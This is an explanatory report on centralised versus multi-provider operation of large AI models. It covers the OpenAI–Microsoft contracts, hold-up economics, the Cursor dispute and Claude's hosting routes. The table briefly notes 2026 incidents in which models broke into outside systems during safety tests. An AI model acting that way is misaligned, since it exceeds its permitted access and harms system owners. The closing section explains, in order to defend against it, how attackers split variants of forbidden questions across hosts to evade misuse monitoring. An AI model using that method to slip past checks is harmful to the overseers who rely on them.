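# Who Should Run Very Large AI Systems: One Organisation or Many Providers

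## The jobs that can be divided, and four tests for dividing them

A very large AI system is a computer program that has learned from enormous amounts of text and other data to do work such as answering questions, writing software and summarising documents. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips and produces a file of numbers called the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can then run the system, which engineers call inference. Inference can happen in a different building from training and under different management.

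In practice many organisations share the work. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started from 36 model companies, gathered more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, investors, and firms that build products on other firms' models. The count is rough. It falls to 4,520 without the names that appear only once or twice, and public documents omit private deals.

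Operation is centralised when one organisation holds the weights, runs the model, sets the rules of use and is responsible for the results. It is decentralised when independent organisations divide those jobs. Most real systems fall somewhere in between.

### One request, five jobs

Suppose a hospital clerk presses a button in the hospital's records software to get a one-page summary of a patient's record. The software sends the text of the record, with an instruction, to a data centre, where a model writes the summary and returns it a few seconds later. The clerk sees one product, but providing it involves five jobs, and a different organisation could do each.

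The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how it behaves. It might be a company such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Universities and national laboratories train models too. A hospital group could in principle train its own, but few could justify the cost. The company that sells the records software may then adapt the model further by refining its instructions, connecting it to hospital data or altering some of the weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts all of this as fine-tuning and treats it as an investment that the product company makes, separately from the developer.

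Then someone has to keep the weights. The developer may hold the only copies, or give some to cloud companies, which rent out computers, so that they can run the model for their own customers. It may also publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run, but it cannot then recall the copies. Xu and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree, since a developer can release documentation and tools for adaptation while holding back the weights. Open-weight models are widely adapted. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, as of August 2026.

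The host is the organisation whose computers run the model and answer requests. For the clerk's summary, the host could be the developer, a cloud company with a licence, or, if the weights are public, the hospital itself. These choices can coexist. Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen's weights and also charges customers to use the same models on its own cloud.

Several parties set rules of use. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and write a usage policy into its contracts. The host can filter traffic and close accounts. The software company writes the instruction that goes out with every record, and the hospital decides which staff may press the button. The best place for a rule depends on who can enforce it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which the developer can do more reliably in the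 model itself than product companies can by each adding their own safeguard. But the developer cannot know whether a particular clerk has a good reason to open a particular patient's file.

Now suppose that the summary omits an allergy and a doctor who relies on it prescribes the wrong drug. Someone has to answer to the patient. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts the parties with the definitions in the European Union's AI Act: the provider develops an AI system and brings it to market under its own name, and the deployer uses the system under its authority. An organisation that runs a system on other people counts as the deployer. On that reading the hospital is the deployer and the software company the provider, while the model's developer comes in as an upstream provider if the model was the part that failed. (Xu and colleagues use "deployer" for the software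 company, a common source of confusion between the economic and the legal literature.)

These legal positions can change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act, and that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective components and software. A hospital that reworked its summariser might therefore take on a maker's duties, if the summariser counts as high-risk. American courts are still working through the problem. The same work describes *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of how far laws written for human conduct can deal with breaches by models and agents a company operates, after those breaches happen.

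### Which jobs, and how far

Any one of these jobs can be done by a single organisation while another is divided among many. Qwen has one developer and any number of keepers and hosts. A developer could instead give copies of its model to three cloud companies and bind them all by contract to the same usage policy, which would keep training and rules central but disperse hosting. Or many owners of computers could pool them to train a model that one company then hosts. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates the creators, hosts and users of a model, and allows for one body filling several of these roles and for several bodies sharing one.

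So "centralised" describes a job better than it describes a whole system, and it comes in degrees. The degree depends partly on how many organisations do the job and whether any of them can give the others orders. Ten data centres under one management have only one operator. Two separate companies may have no one above them who can settle a disagreement, even if each has only a single building.

A system spread across many providers can still depend on a few suppliers. Cen and colleagues are concerned with chokepoints, where a few suppliers control something that many others need, so a local failure can spread through the whole system. Ten independent hosts that all depend on one chip maker share a chokepoint, however hard they compete for the hospital's business.

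### Four questions to put to any division of the work

The efficiency test is how much a unit of work costs. For the hospital, the unit is one summarised record. Hosts usually count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The cost includes the host's bill and the staff time spent choosing a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the output. Cen and colleagues attribute the division of labour in AI to efficiency, since organisations that specialise get better at their part. A vendor can also spread the cost of development over many customers, which a customer that builds only for itself cannot do. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explains this advantage for software in general.

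The test for accountability is who can find the fault and who must answer for it, and these may be different organisations. After the missed allergy, the hospital may have to answer to the patient without being able to find out whether the model skipped a line, the software cut the record short or the host had quietly switched to a cheaper model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user at the end of a chain may not know of a risk. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; a supplier may not know that it has created a risk; and some risks come only from the combination of parts, so they do not appear until the system is in use. A single operator has no such chain to reconstruct, but it holds all the evidence about its own mistakes, and the patient's lawyer will see that evidence only if a court or regulator can compel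 its release.

The security test is how many places and people need protection. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so each additional host means another data centre to protect, along with its administrators and network connections. User data, such as a patient's record, also travels to the host and needs protection there. Publishing the weights removes the risk of their theft but gives up control over who runs the model and for what. If the model runs at only one site, however, an intruder or a power failure there affects every user at once.

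One test is incentives, meaning who gains from doing the job well. A contractor that keeps whatever it saves will look hard for savings, including some that the customer would dislike, such as using a smaller model that misses more allergies. A salaried department has less reason to look for savings or improvements. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory adds that gaining decision rights gives a party more reason to invest, and giving them up leaves it with less. Shifting control between two organisations therefore changes how hard both try.

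The answers to these questions often conflict. For example, a fourth host may lower the price of a summary through competition, but it also adds another place to guard.

### Why firms make some things and buy others

Long before AI, economists faced this problem when they asked why anyone runs a firm if markets coordinate work well. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, answered that using a market has a cost. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. A long contract avoids repeated bargaining, but the longer it runs, the less the buyer can foresee what it will want, so the contract sets outer limits and leaves the details for later. Inside a firm, a manager settles those details by giving instructions. In Coase's example, a workman moves to another department because he is ordered to, not because relative prices have changed.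 The costs of using a market, as distinct from the cost of producing what is bought, are called transaction costs.

Managing people has a cost too, or one giant firm would do everything. Coase argued that as a firm takes on more activities, each extra one becomes more expensive to organise, and managers start to allocate resources badly. The firm grows until doing one more thing inside costs as much as buying it. Vertical integration is when a firm takes over a stage of production that it used to buy from a supplier or leave to a customer, as when a developer builds its own data centres or a cloud company starts to train models. If the hospital hosted its own summariser, it would no longer have to negotiate confidentiality terms with an outside host, but it would need engineers on call and expensive machines that sit idle at night.

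*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the argument to data centres. Raw chips are so hard to operate that one firm can profit by controlling everything from the chip to the finished token, and firms that sell tokens keep the profit that firms renting out chips by the hour miss. The paper also predicts that AI will shrink firms elsewhere, because it lowers the cost of searching, negotiating and monitoring. Coase gives a reason to doubt this. He observed, when writing about the telephone, that most inventions lower the cost of management as well as the cost of dealing in markets, and that the size of firms depends on which falls further.

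Law also affects how much work a firm does itself. Coase noted that a tax on sales between firms encourages firms to grow, because transfers inside a firm are not taxed. The European rule on substantial modification tends to have the opposite effect, because it places extra duties on a customer that does more of the work itself.

Coase's argument explains why the boundary exists but is of limited help with a particular purchase. Williamson (2009) filled that gap in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, by asking how purchases differ. The most important difference is whether the parties have to make investments that would lose value in any other use. If they don't, the good is generic and a simple purchase works well. If they do, a market that began with many bidders narrows to two parties who depend on each other, and each has a reason to stop cooperating when something costly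 and unforeseen happens. A common owner can settle the matter by instruction, but this weakens motivation, because in Williamson's scheme firms have stronger control and weaker incentives than markets.

The clerk's summary is close to a generic good if ten hosts can run the same published model. It is much less generic if the software company has spent two years learning the failings of one developer's model, which is the kind of lock-in that Xu and colleagues study. In their theoretical model, a merger between the developer and the product company removes the licence fee and encourages adaptation, but it also commits the product to one model when a rival's might be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises total welfare when this learning is strong and can lower it when the learning is weak. Nobody has yet measured how strong it is for a hospital.

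Williamson argued that a merged firm can do worse than two separate firms, even if it plans to leave each part alone and step in only where that helps, because the plan depends on promises that nobody can enforce. The new owner promises that the acquired unit will keep its earnings, but the owner controls the accounts. The unit promises to take care of equipment that it no longer owns, but neglect comes to light late and is hard to prove. Williamson also reported that by 2006 economists had run more than 800 empirical tests of the theory, with broadly favourable results. He founded the theory he was assessing, and all of those tests predate the present AI industry.

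Many purchases fall between building and buying. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) calls an activity hybrid when a firm keeps direct control of some elements and buys others, as a hospital would if it ran a published model on rented computers.

Much of this reasoning rests on the idea of an incomplete contract, one that cannot cover every situation that may arise. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, observed that all actual contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things. Someone must then have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart proposed that owning an asset means having the right to decide how to use it wherever the contract doesn't specify.

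The hospital's contract may set a price, a response time and a duty of confidentiality without covering whether the developer can retire the version of the model that the hospital spent six months checking. The developer owns the weights, so it makes that decision, and the hospital's dependence weakens its position in any renegotiation (economists call this hold-up). With an open-weight model, the hospital makes the decision instead, because it can keep its own copy and run the old version for as long as it likes.

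Hart also differs from Coase and Williamson in treating a firm as control over assets, where they treat it chiefly as authority over people. He conceded that buying an asset is worth little if the person who runs it is irreplaceable. A government or company that acquired a developer's weights without the engineers who understand them would face that problem.

Six existing cases and one family of proposals divide the five jobs as shown below. DeepSeek and Kimi are Chinese open-weight models. INTELLECT is a series of models, some of them trained with the help of many separate computer owners. The test breaches are incidents in 2026 in which models broke into outside computer systems during safety tests. The Pentagon is the United States Department of Defense. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

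| Arrangement | Trains the model | Keeps the weights | Hosts it | Sets and enforces rules | Answers for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI | OpenAI and its cloud partners | One cloud, later three | OpenAI, plus each cloud's own terms | OpenAI or the cloud that sold the service |
| Claude on several clouds | Anthropic | Anthropic and hosting clouds | Anthropic and several clouds | Anthropic, partly through the clouds | Anthropic or the cloud that sold the service |
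| DeepSeek and Kimi | One developer each | Anyone | Many unrelated hosts | Mostly each host | Unsettled among developer, host and user |
| INTELLECT | One coordinator, many owners of computers | Anyone | Anyone | Mostly each host | Unsettled among more parties still |
| The 2026 test breaches | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, with outside firms for some tests | The developer; outside testers' share unsettled |
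| The Pentagon and Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and approved contractors | Approved contractors | In dispute between seller and buyer | Chiefly the department, for its own operations |
| A single AGI project | One national or international body | The same body | The same body | The body and its governments | The governments behind it |

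## OpenAI and Microsoft: from one exclusive cloud to three

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a research laboratory with fast-growing computing costs and no wish to become a product company. OpenAI agreed to make Azure, Microsoft's cloud, its only cloud. OpenAI trained the models and Microsoft ran them. By October 2026 Amazon and Google were running OpenAI's models too, and Microsoft was training models of its own. By then the two companies had rewritten their contract several times, and most of the changes gave something to each side.

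### What each side gained, 2019 to 2025

When OpenAI (2019) announced the deal, it explained that more powerful models needed more computing power, which took capital. The obvious way to raise money was to sell a product, but this would have changed the laboratory's focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI gained cash and a partner in building supercomputers, and Microsoft gained a customer that could not take its work to another cloud. Microsoft (2019) said that OpenAI would port its services to Azure, meaning that it would rework its software to run there. OpenAI kept control over what it sold. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, said in Fortune (2019) that it could license any given technology but was not obliged to. The magazine also pointed out that some of the $1 billion might return to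 Microsoft as payment for cloud services.

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2023) announced a third investment from Microsoft, worth several billion dollars. Microsoft's Azure remained the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's research, products and API. An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software, such as the hospital's records software, send requests to a model and receive answers. Microsoft also sold access to the same models through its Azure OpenAI Service. Even under this exclusive arrangement, a hospital could therefore buy from either company, and the model that wrote the summary would run on Microsoft's computers in both cases.

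The exclusivity began to loosen in January 2025, as OpenAI was joining other partners in Stargate, a programme to build new data centres. Microsoft (2025) exchanged its exclusive claim on new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could look elsewhere for additional computers if Microsoft had the first chance to supply them. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. Microsoft kept the API on Azure and the right to use OpenAI's technology in products such as Copilot, both until 2030, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services. That summer, according to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI made a deal to run its services on Google's cloud as well.

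The October 2025 agreement was a larger trade. Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft was left with a stake of about 27 percent, which OpenAI (2025) valued at roughly $135 billion. OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products from 2030 to 2032, and accepted that Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others. Microsoft's rights covered the weights and the code for running them, which gave it some protection if relations broke down.

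OpenAI gained more freedom to choose its hosts. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI could put products other than its API on any cloud. It could also develop some products with other companies, publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria, and offer the API to American national security agencies on any cloud. The API would stay on Azure for all other customers until AGI arrived.

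### From Azure to Amazon and Google

Four months later, in February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to spend $100 billion on computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud. The two also planned a service for running AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. This new kind of product was hard to classify as either an API or something else. An ordinary API is stateless, so after the hospital's software sends a record and gets back a summary, the next request starts from nothing. The planned service was stateful, so an agent would keep its memory and its work from one step to the next.

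On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their own terms had not changed. Azure remained the exclusive host for stateless APIs, including any that came out of the work with Amazon. But OpenAI's published summary of the October terms had divided products only into API and non-API, and did not mention state. A service that remembers its work while calling a model thousands of times does not fit clearly into either category. Hart's theory of incomplete contracts deals with gaps like this, and the right to decide how to fill them can be worth billions.

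Microsoft's executives worried that Amazon's service would breach the exclusivity terms, and the company considered legal action, according to press reports in The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. Microsoft did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft. Meanwhile, AWS was the only outside cloud company with the right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents, but Azure continued to host it.

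The companies settled the matter on 27 April 2026 with another agreement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can now offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own until 2030, up to a total cap, however far the technology advances. New OpenAI products still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need.

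A day later AWS began a limited preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, its service for using models from many developers. AWS also offered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the stateful agent service, which logs every action an agent takes and runs all its inference through Bedrock.

Google followed on 21 October, when OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud. The service launched as an invitation-only preview of three models, which approved customers could use for development and internal testing but not for live products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Slashdot's headline, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026), therefore slightly overstated their availability. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026) reported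 that OpenAI and Google planned to open the service to all customers in the following weeks.

The main gain for customers is a lower cost of using a market, in Coase's sense. A hospital that already rents computers from Google can add OpenAI's models to the same invoice and count the purchase towards any sum it has promised to spend. It can also switch between OpenAI's models and Google's own without negotiating with a new supplier. According to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026), customers still have to establish who can see their information, how the service records activity, and what happens to the data after a request. Google has promised to keep prompts and outputs within set boundaries and not to train models on them. The change does worse on the security test, because Google's computers need working copies of the models to process requests. A model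 may also develop faults on one platform that do not appear on another.

### The AGI clause

For most of this period, the contract also contained a term that could have ended much of Microsoft's access at once. The 2019 plan was to license technology short of AGI. Under OpenAI's later wording, reported by VentureBeat, a system that reached AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences and all other commercial terms between the two companies. Microsoft would have kept only the older models. The term suited OpenAI's founding purpose, because its non-profit parent could raise money from an investor without handing over the technology it most wanted to control.

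The non-profit's six-member board would decide when AGI had arrived. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler called this a huge conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration. The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, also defined AGI vaguely. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) gives the definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

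If OpenAI had declared AGI and Microsoft had gone to court, the judge would have had to decide whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages, whether physical work counts, which humans to compare the system with, and how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. Experts could reasonably disagree on every point. Economists call such a quality non-contractible because it matters a great deal to both parties, but they cannot describe it in a form that a court could enforce. The model might also have become commercially obsolete before the lawsuit ended.

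The companies seem to have tried to settle when AGI had arrived by setting a profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information on an unpublished 2023 agreement. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. An auditor can check profits, but they are a poor measure of ability, since competition could hold down the earnings of a very capable system, and a company might earn $100 billion from narrow tools. The threshold would also have been slow to reach, because OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029, as The Decoder pointed out.

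The profit figure looks less strange beside Microsoft's own plans. In early 2023, Microsoft was targeting a $92 billion return on its investment, according to internal documents reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the two figures describe the same entitlement, Microsoft would have lost its rights only after OpenAI could pay it nearly all of that return. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is right, the clause was much weaker than OpenAI's public wording suggested.

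OpenAI's sole right to declare AGI could still matter in negotiations even if OpenAI never used it, because it looked like a way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. The agreement of October 2025 therefore added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration. The panel would have been less self-interested than OpenAI's board, but it would have had to apply the same undefined terms, and Siegler doubted that it could define what nobody else could. By then a declaration would have had less effect, because Microsoft's rights to models and products already extended past AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended the API exclusivity, the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

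The April 2026 announcement does not mention AGI. It promises payments to Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison's best reading of this phrase is that the AGI clause no longer applies, and that reading is reasonable. Payments now depend on a date and a dollar limit, both of which a court can check.

### Hold-up, with numbers

When OpenAI moved its services to Azure in 2019, it spent money adapting them to Microsoft's cloud. This exposed it to hold-up, the risk that Microsoft would use that dependence to demand better terms. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from either company's accounts.

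Suppose a developer must spend 25 to adapt its models and software to Cloud A, after which the service is worth 40 on Cloud A and 4 anywhere else. The developer and Cloud A have not agreed on a binding price, so they bargain after the developer has spent the money. If the talks fail, the developer leaves and gets 4, so an agreement creates a gain of 36. If they split that gain equally, the developer ends up with 4 + 18 = 22, which is 3 less than it spent. The 25 does not affect the split, because the developer has spent it whether the talks succeed or fail. The developer can foresee this loss and does not invest, so both sides lose a project that would have produced a net gain of 40 − 25 = 15.

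If the developer could also use Cloud B, where the service would be worth 20, its fallback rises from 4 to 20 and the gain from staying with Cloud A falls to 20. The developer gets its fallback plus half of that gain, 20 + 10 = 30, so it makes a profit of 5 and invests. It still runs the service on Cloud A. Cloud A also does better, because it now receives 10, whereas without Cloud B its share would have been 18 of a project that never started.

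If the service is worth V on Cloud A and r elsewhere, a developer with equal bargaining power receives r + (V − r)/2, which is (V + r)/2. If V is 40 and the investment costs 25, the developer breaks even when r is 10 and profits when r is higher.

Cloud A can also solve this by paying the developer in advance, for example 5. The developer then ends with 22 + 5 − 25 = 2 and Cloud A with 13, so both gain without a second cloud.

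### How well the record fits

OpenAI invested in 2019, when it had only one cloud. This contradicts the plain version of the model but fits the version with an advance payment. Microsoft put in $1 billion at the start and about $13 billion by early 2023, and built machines for OpenAI's use.

The order of events also fits. Microsoft's hold on OpenAI weakened each time OpenAI had another source of computing. Its exclusivity on new capacity became a right of first refusal as Stargate began, and its exclusive licence ended two months after Amazon offered up to $50 billion. But there were other causes. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for its corporate restructuring, which had little to do with any investment in Azure, and Microsoft gained a great deal in those talks.

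The number 4 is the part of the model that fits this case least well. In the model, a service loses most of its value on other clouds because the developer has shaped it around one. But OpenAI's models reached Bedrock a day after the contract allowed it, and OpenAI had been using Google's cloud since the previous summer. Engineers had no doubt prepared for the move to Amazon since February, and a limited preview is less than a full service. Even so, the contract seems to have held OpenAI on Azure more firmly than the technology did. A contract is easier to undo, because the parties can renegotiate it in a few weeks.

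The model also omits that Microsoft was at risk too, having spent billions on a developer that had the right to declare AGI and leave the partnership, and that Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Because its stake is 27 percent, each extra dollar it takes from OpenAI costs it about 27 cents as a shareholder, so it has less reason than Cloud A to demand more money. Outsiders cannot tell how the companies divided the gains, because their announcements do not give the prices or the percentage of revenue that OpenAI shares.

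### What exclusivity paid for

The same arithmetic can also support exclusivity. Suppose that Cloud A must also spend 12 on machines that are of no use to anyone else. As the only host, it gets 18 from the bargain and has 6 left after buying them, so it can afford to advance the developer 4. The developer then makes 1, Cloud A makes 2, and the project goes ahead. If Cloud B is available from the start, Cloud A's share falls to 10, which is less than the 12 it would have to spend, so it does not buy the machines. The developer could offer to pay part of the cost, but only if it had the cash.

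By its own account, OpenAI was short of capital in 2019, and Microsoft built supercomputers on which OpenAI trained all of its models. An investor that risks this much on an unproven laboratory wants some assurance that the laboratory will not take its business to a competitor as soon as it succeeds. Bloomberg reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the investments in court in 2026 by saying that Microsoft had taken the risk.

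Amazon is the most obvious company that might have invested in OpenAI in Microsoft's place, since OpenAI had named AWS as a donor when it was founded in 2015. Nadella complained to his staff at the time that AWS had "sneaked in", according to court documents that GeekWire describes. But donating to a small non-profit is very different from investing a billion dollars, and Amazon made an investment of that size only in 2026, when OpenAI was already one of the best-known companies in the world. The argument for exclusivity is therefore much stronger for 2019 than for 2025. Once OpenAI could raise money from many sources, the term that kept its API on Azure until 2030 still protected Microsoft's earlier investment, but it was no longer needed to make new investment possible.

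### Microsoft starts to build

Microsoft sells computing to OpenAI and buys models from it. Copilot depends on OpenAI technology that Microsoft licenses until 2032, but since April 2026 Microsoft's competitors have been able to sell the same technology. Microsoft therefore has a reason to build its own models, even if they are worse for a while.

In August 2025 Microsoft began public testing of MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained itself. An agreement with OpenAI that October gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI independently, which the earlier terms had ruled out until 2030, according to The Decoder. Under the agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the models would be subject to thresholds on computing power, which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

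An in-house model can pay for itself before customers prefer it. In the example with two clouds, suppose Cloud A trains a model that would bring it 10 without the developer. The developer's fallback is still 20, so an agreement now adds only 40 − 20 − 10 = 10. Cloud A's share rises from 10 to 15, and the developer's falls from 30 to 25, which only just covers what it spent. A buyer's own model can therefore weaken the supplier's reason to invest, as a cloud's power over a developer can.

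### Cursor: dependence one layer down

Other companies depend on OpenAI much as OpenAI once depended on Azure. One is Cursor, which makes a program that helps people write software using models from several developers. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract that supplied Cursor with models, and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November.

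OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies, including Twitter after he bought it, had broken contracts before. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided. Clubic reports that it also said it would supply Cursor with no new models. Rivalry could explain the same decision, since Musk's Grok chatbot competes with ChatGPT and Musk had just lost a lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's notice does not show how much each reason counted.

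A company that has spent years fitting its product to one supplier's models cannot redo that work in 76 days. Cursor had some protection because it already offered models from other developers and, since October 2025, had its own coding model, Composer. This gave it a better fallback than a product built on OpenAI alone would have had, though customers who wanted OpenAI's models could still have left.

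OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, so Grok Build ended up with more access than it had in August.

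When both sides gain from trade, the bargaining model predicts that a threat to leave will change the terms without ending the trade, as happened here. OpenAI also had revenue to lose. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted to raise its sales before a stock-market listing and that SpaceX may hope to rent it data centres, but neither motive is confirmed. OpenAI says the agreement contains stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company has published these protections, so a business that relies on Grok Build cannot judge what might lead to another notice.

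## Claude on several clouds: one developer, several hosts

In September 2025 a business that wanted to use OpenAI's API had to buy it from OpenAI or Microsoft. Anthropic was already selling Claude through its own service and through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft has since joined them. Anthropic alone trains the model and decides how it behaves, but a hospital that wants Claude to summarise patient records can now choose among six products. Some have nearly identical names, and the company that bills the customer is often not the one running the model.

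### Six ways to buy one model

Anthropic's own API is the simplest arrangement. Anthropic runs the service, stores any retained requests, looks for misuse and decides when to retire a model. It still relies on other companies' hardware. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude runs on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and each kind needs its own tuning.

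Amazon sells Claude in two ways, one of which is through Bedrock, a service that also offers OpenAI's models. AWS runs Bedrock's servers, and Anthropic's staff have no access to them, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. AWS also decides which customers may use each model and how heavily. Anthropic seems to keep some control over the heaviest users, because a customer can use up to 5 million input tokens a minute without further approval from Anthropic.

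The other Amazon product has Amazon's name on it and appears on an Amazon bill, but Anthropic operates it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles sign-in and payment, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the text of every request. A hospital could easily buy the wrong product, because Anthropic's programme for HIPAA, the American privacy law for health records, does not cover Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic sends customers who need that coverage to Bedrock. But new features usually reach Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as Anthropic's own API, while Bedrock follows Amazon's timetable and cannot, for example, run code on Anthropic's servers. As Hart's theory would predict, Anthropic has more reason to put effort into a service it controls, although integrating a feature into another company's system also takes time.

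Google Cloud offers a similar pair of versions, "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". Google runs the first and governs its data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Microsoft has no version that it runs itself. Customers of Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of models, can choose between "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", but Anthropic operates both, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The choice determines only whose machines Anthropic uses. Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, is available only on Anthropic's machines, so a hospital that uses it through Foundry sends its records outside Azure. Microsoft also names Anthropic as the data processor and the company that guarantees the level of service.

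| Route | Runs the model | Keeps stored requests | Watches for misuse | Can withdraw a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, partly on Anthropic's terms | AWS, including at Anthropic's request |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Google, with automated checks by Anthropic | Google, which sets retirement dates |
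| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Azure or its own machines | Anthropic | Anthropic, on its usual schedule |

Google's retirement dates can differ from Anthropic's, so a version the hospital has already checked may remain available on one route after it is retired on another. This gives the hospital some protection against hold-up, though less than having its own copy of the weights would.

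Amazon's Bedrock and Google both charge 10 percent more for requests that must stay in a particular region than for requests they can send anywhere. Anthropic charges the same premium on Claude Platform on AWS for requests that must stay in the United States. The premium compensates the host for losing the option to send work to whichever data centre has spare machines, which would keep those machines busier.

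### Who can read the requests

For most Claude models, a business can arrange for nobody to store its requests. The exceptions are Fable and Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required requests and answers for both models to be stored for 30 days, whichever host the customer uses. Anthropic says such rules apply to a model wherever it is offered.

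According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each would look unremarkable alone. Anthropic adds that its staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that its automated systems flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter.

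Many of Amazon's customers disliked the first version of the rule. At launch, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable had to agree to send their requests to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Until then their data had stayed with AWS, a guarantee that had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal reviews. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that without that guarantee Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". American law also requires hospitals to have a contract with any company that handles patient records for them, and they had one with AWS but perhaps not with Anthropic.

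AWS has since changed the arrangement. AWS's *Data retention* says the company stores Fable requests and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but shares nothing with Anthropic. Anthropic still makes human review a condition of access, and Amazon carries it out. This solves the hospital's contract problem but weakens the monitoring somewhat. An attacker who spread 300 versions of a question evenly over three hosts would leave only 100 in each host's records, and no host would see the whole attempt unless the hosts shared their records.

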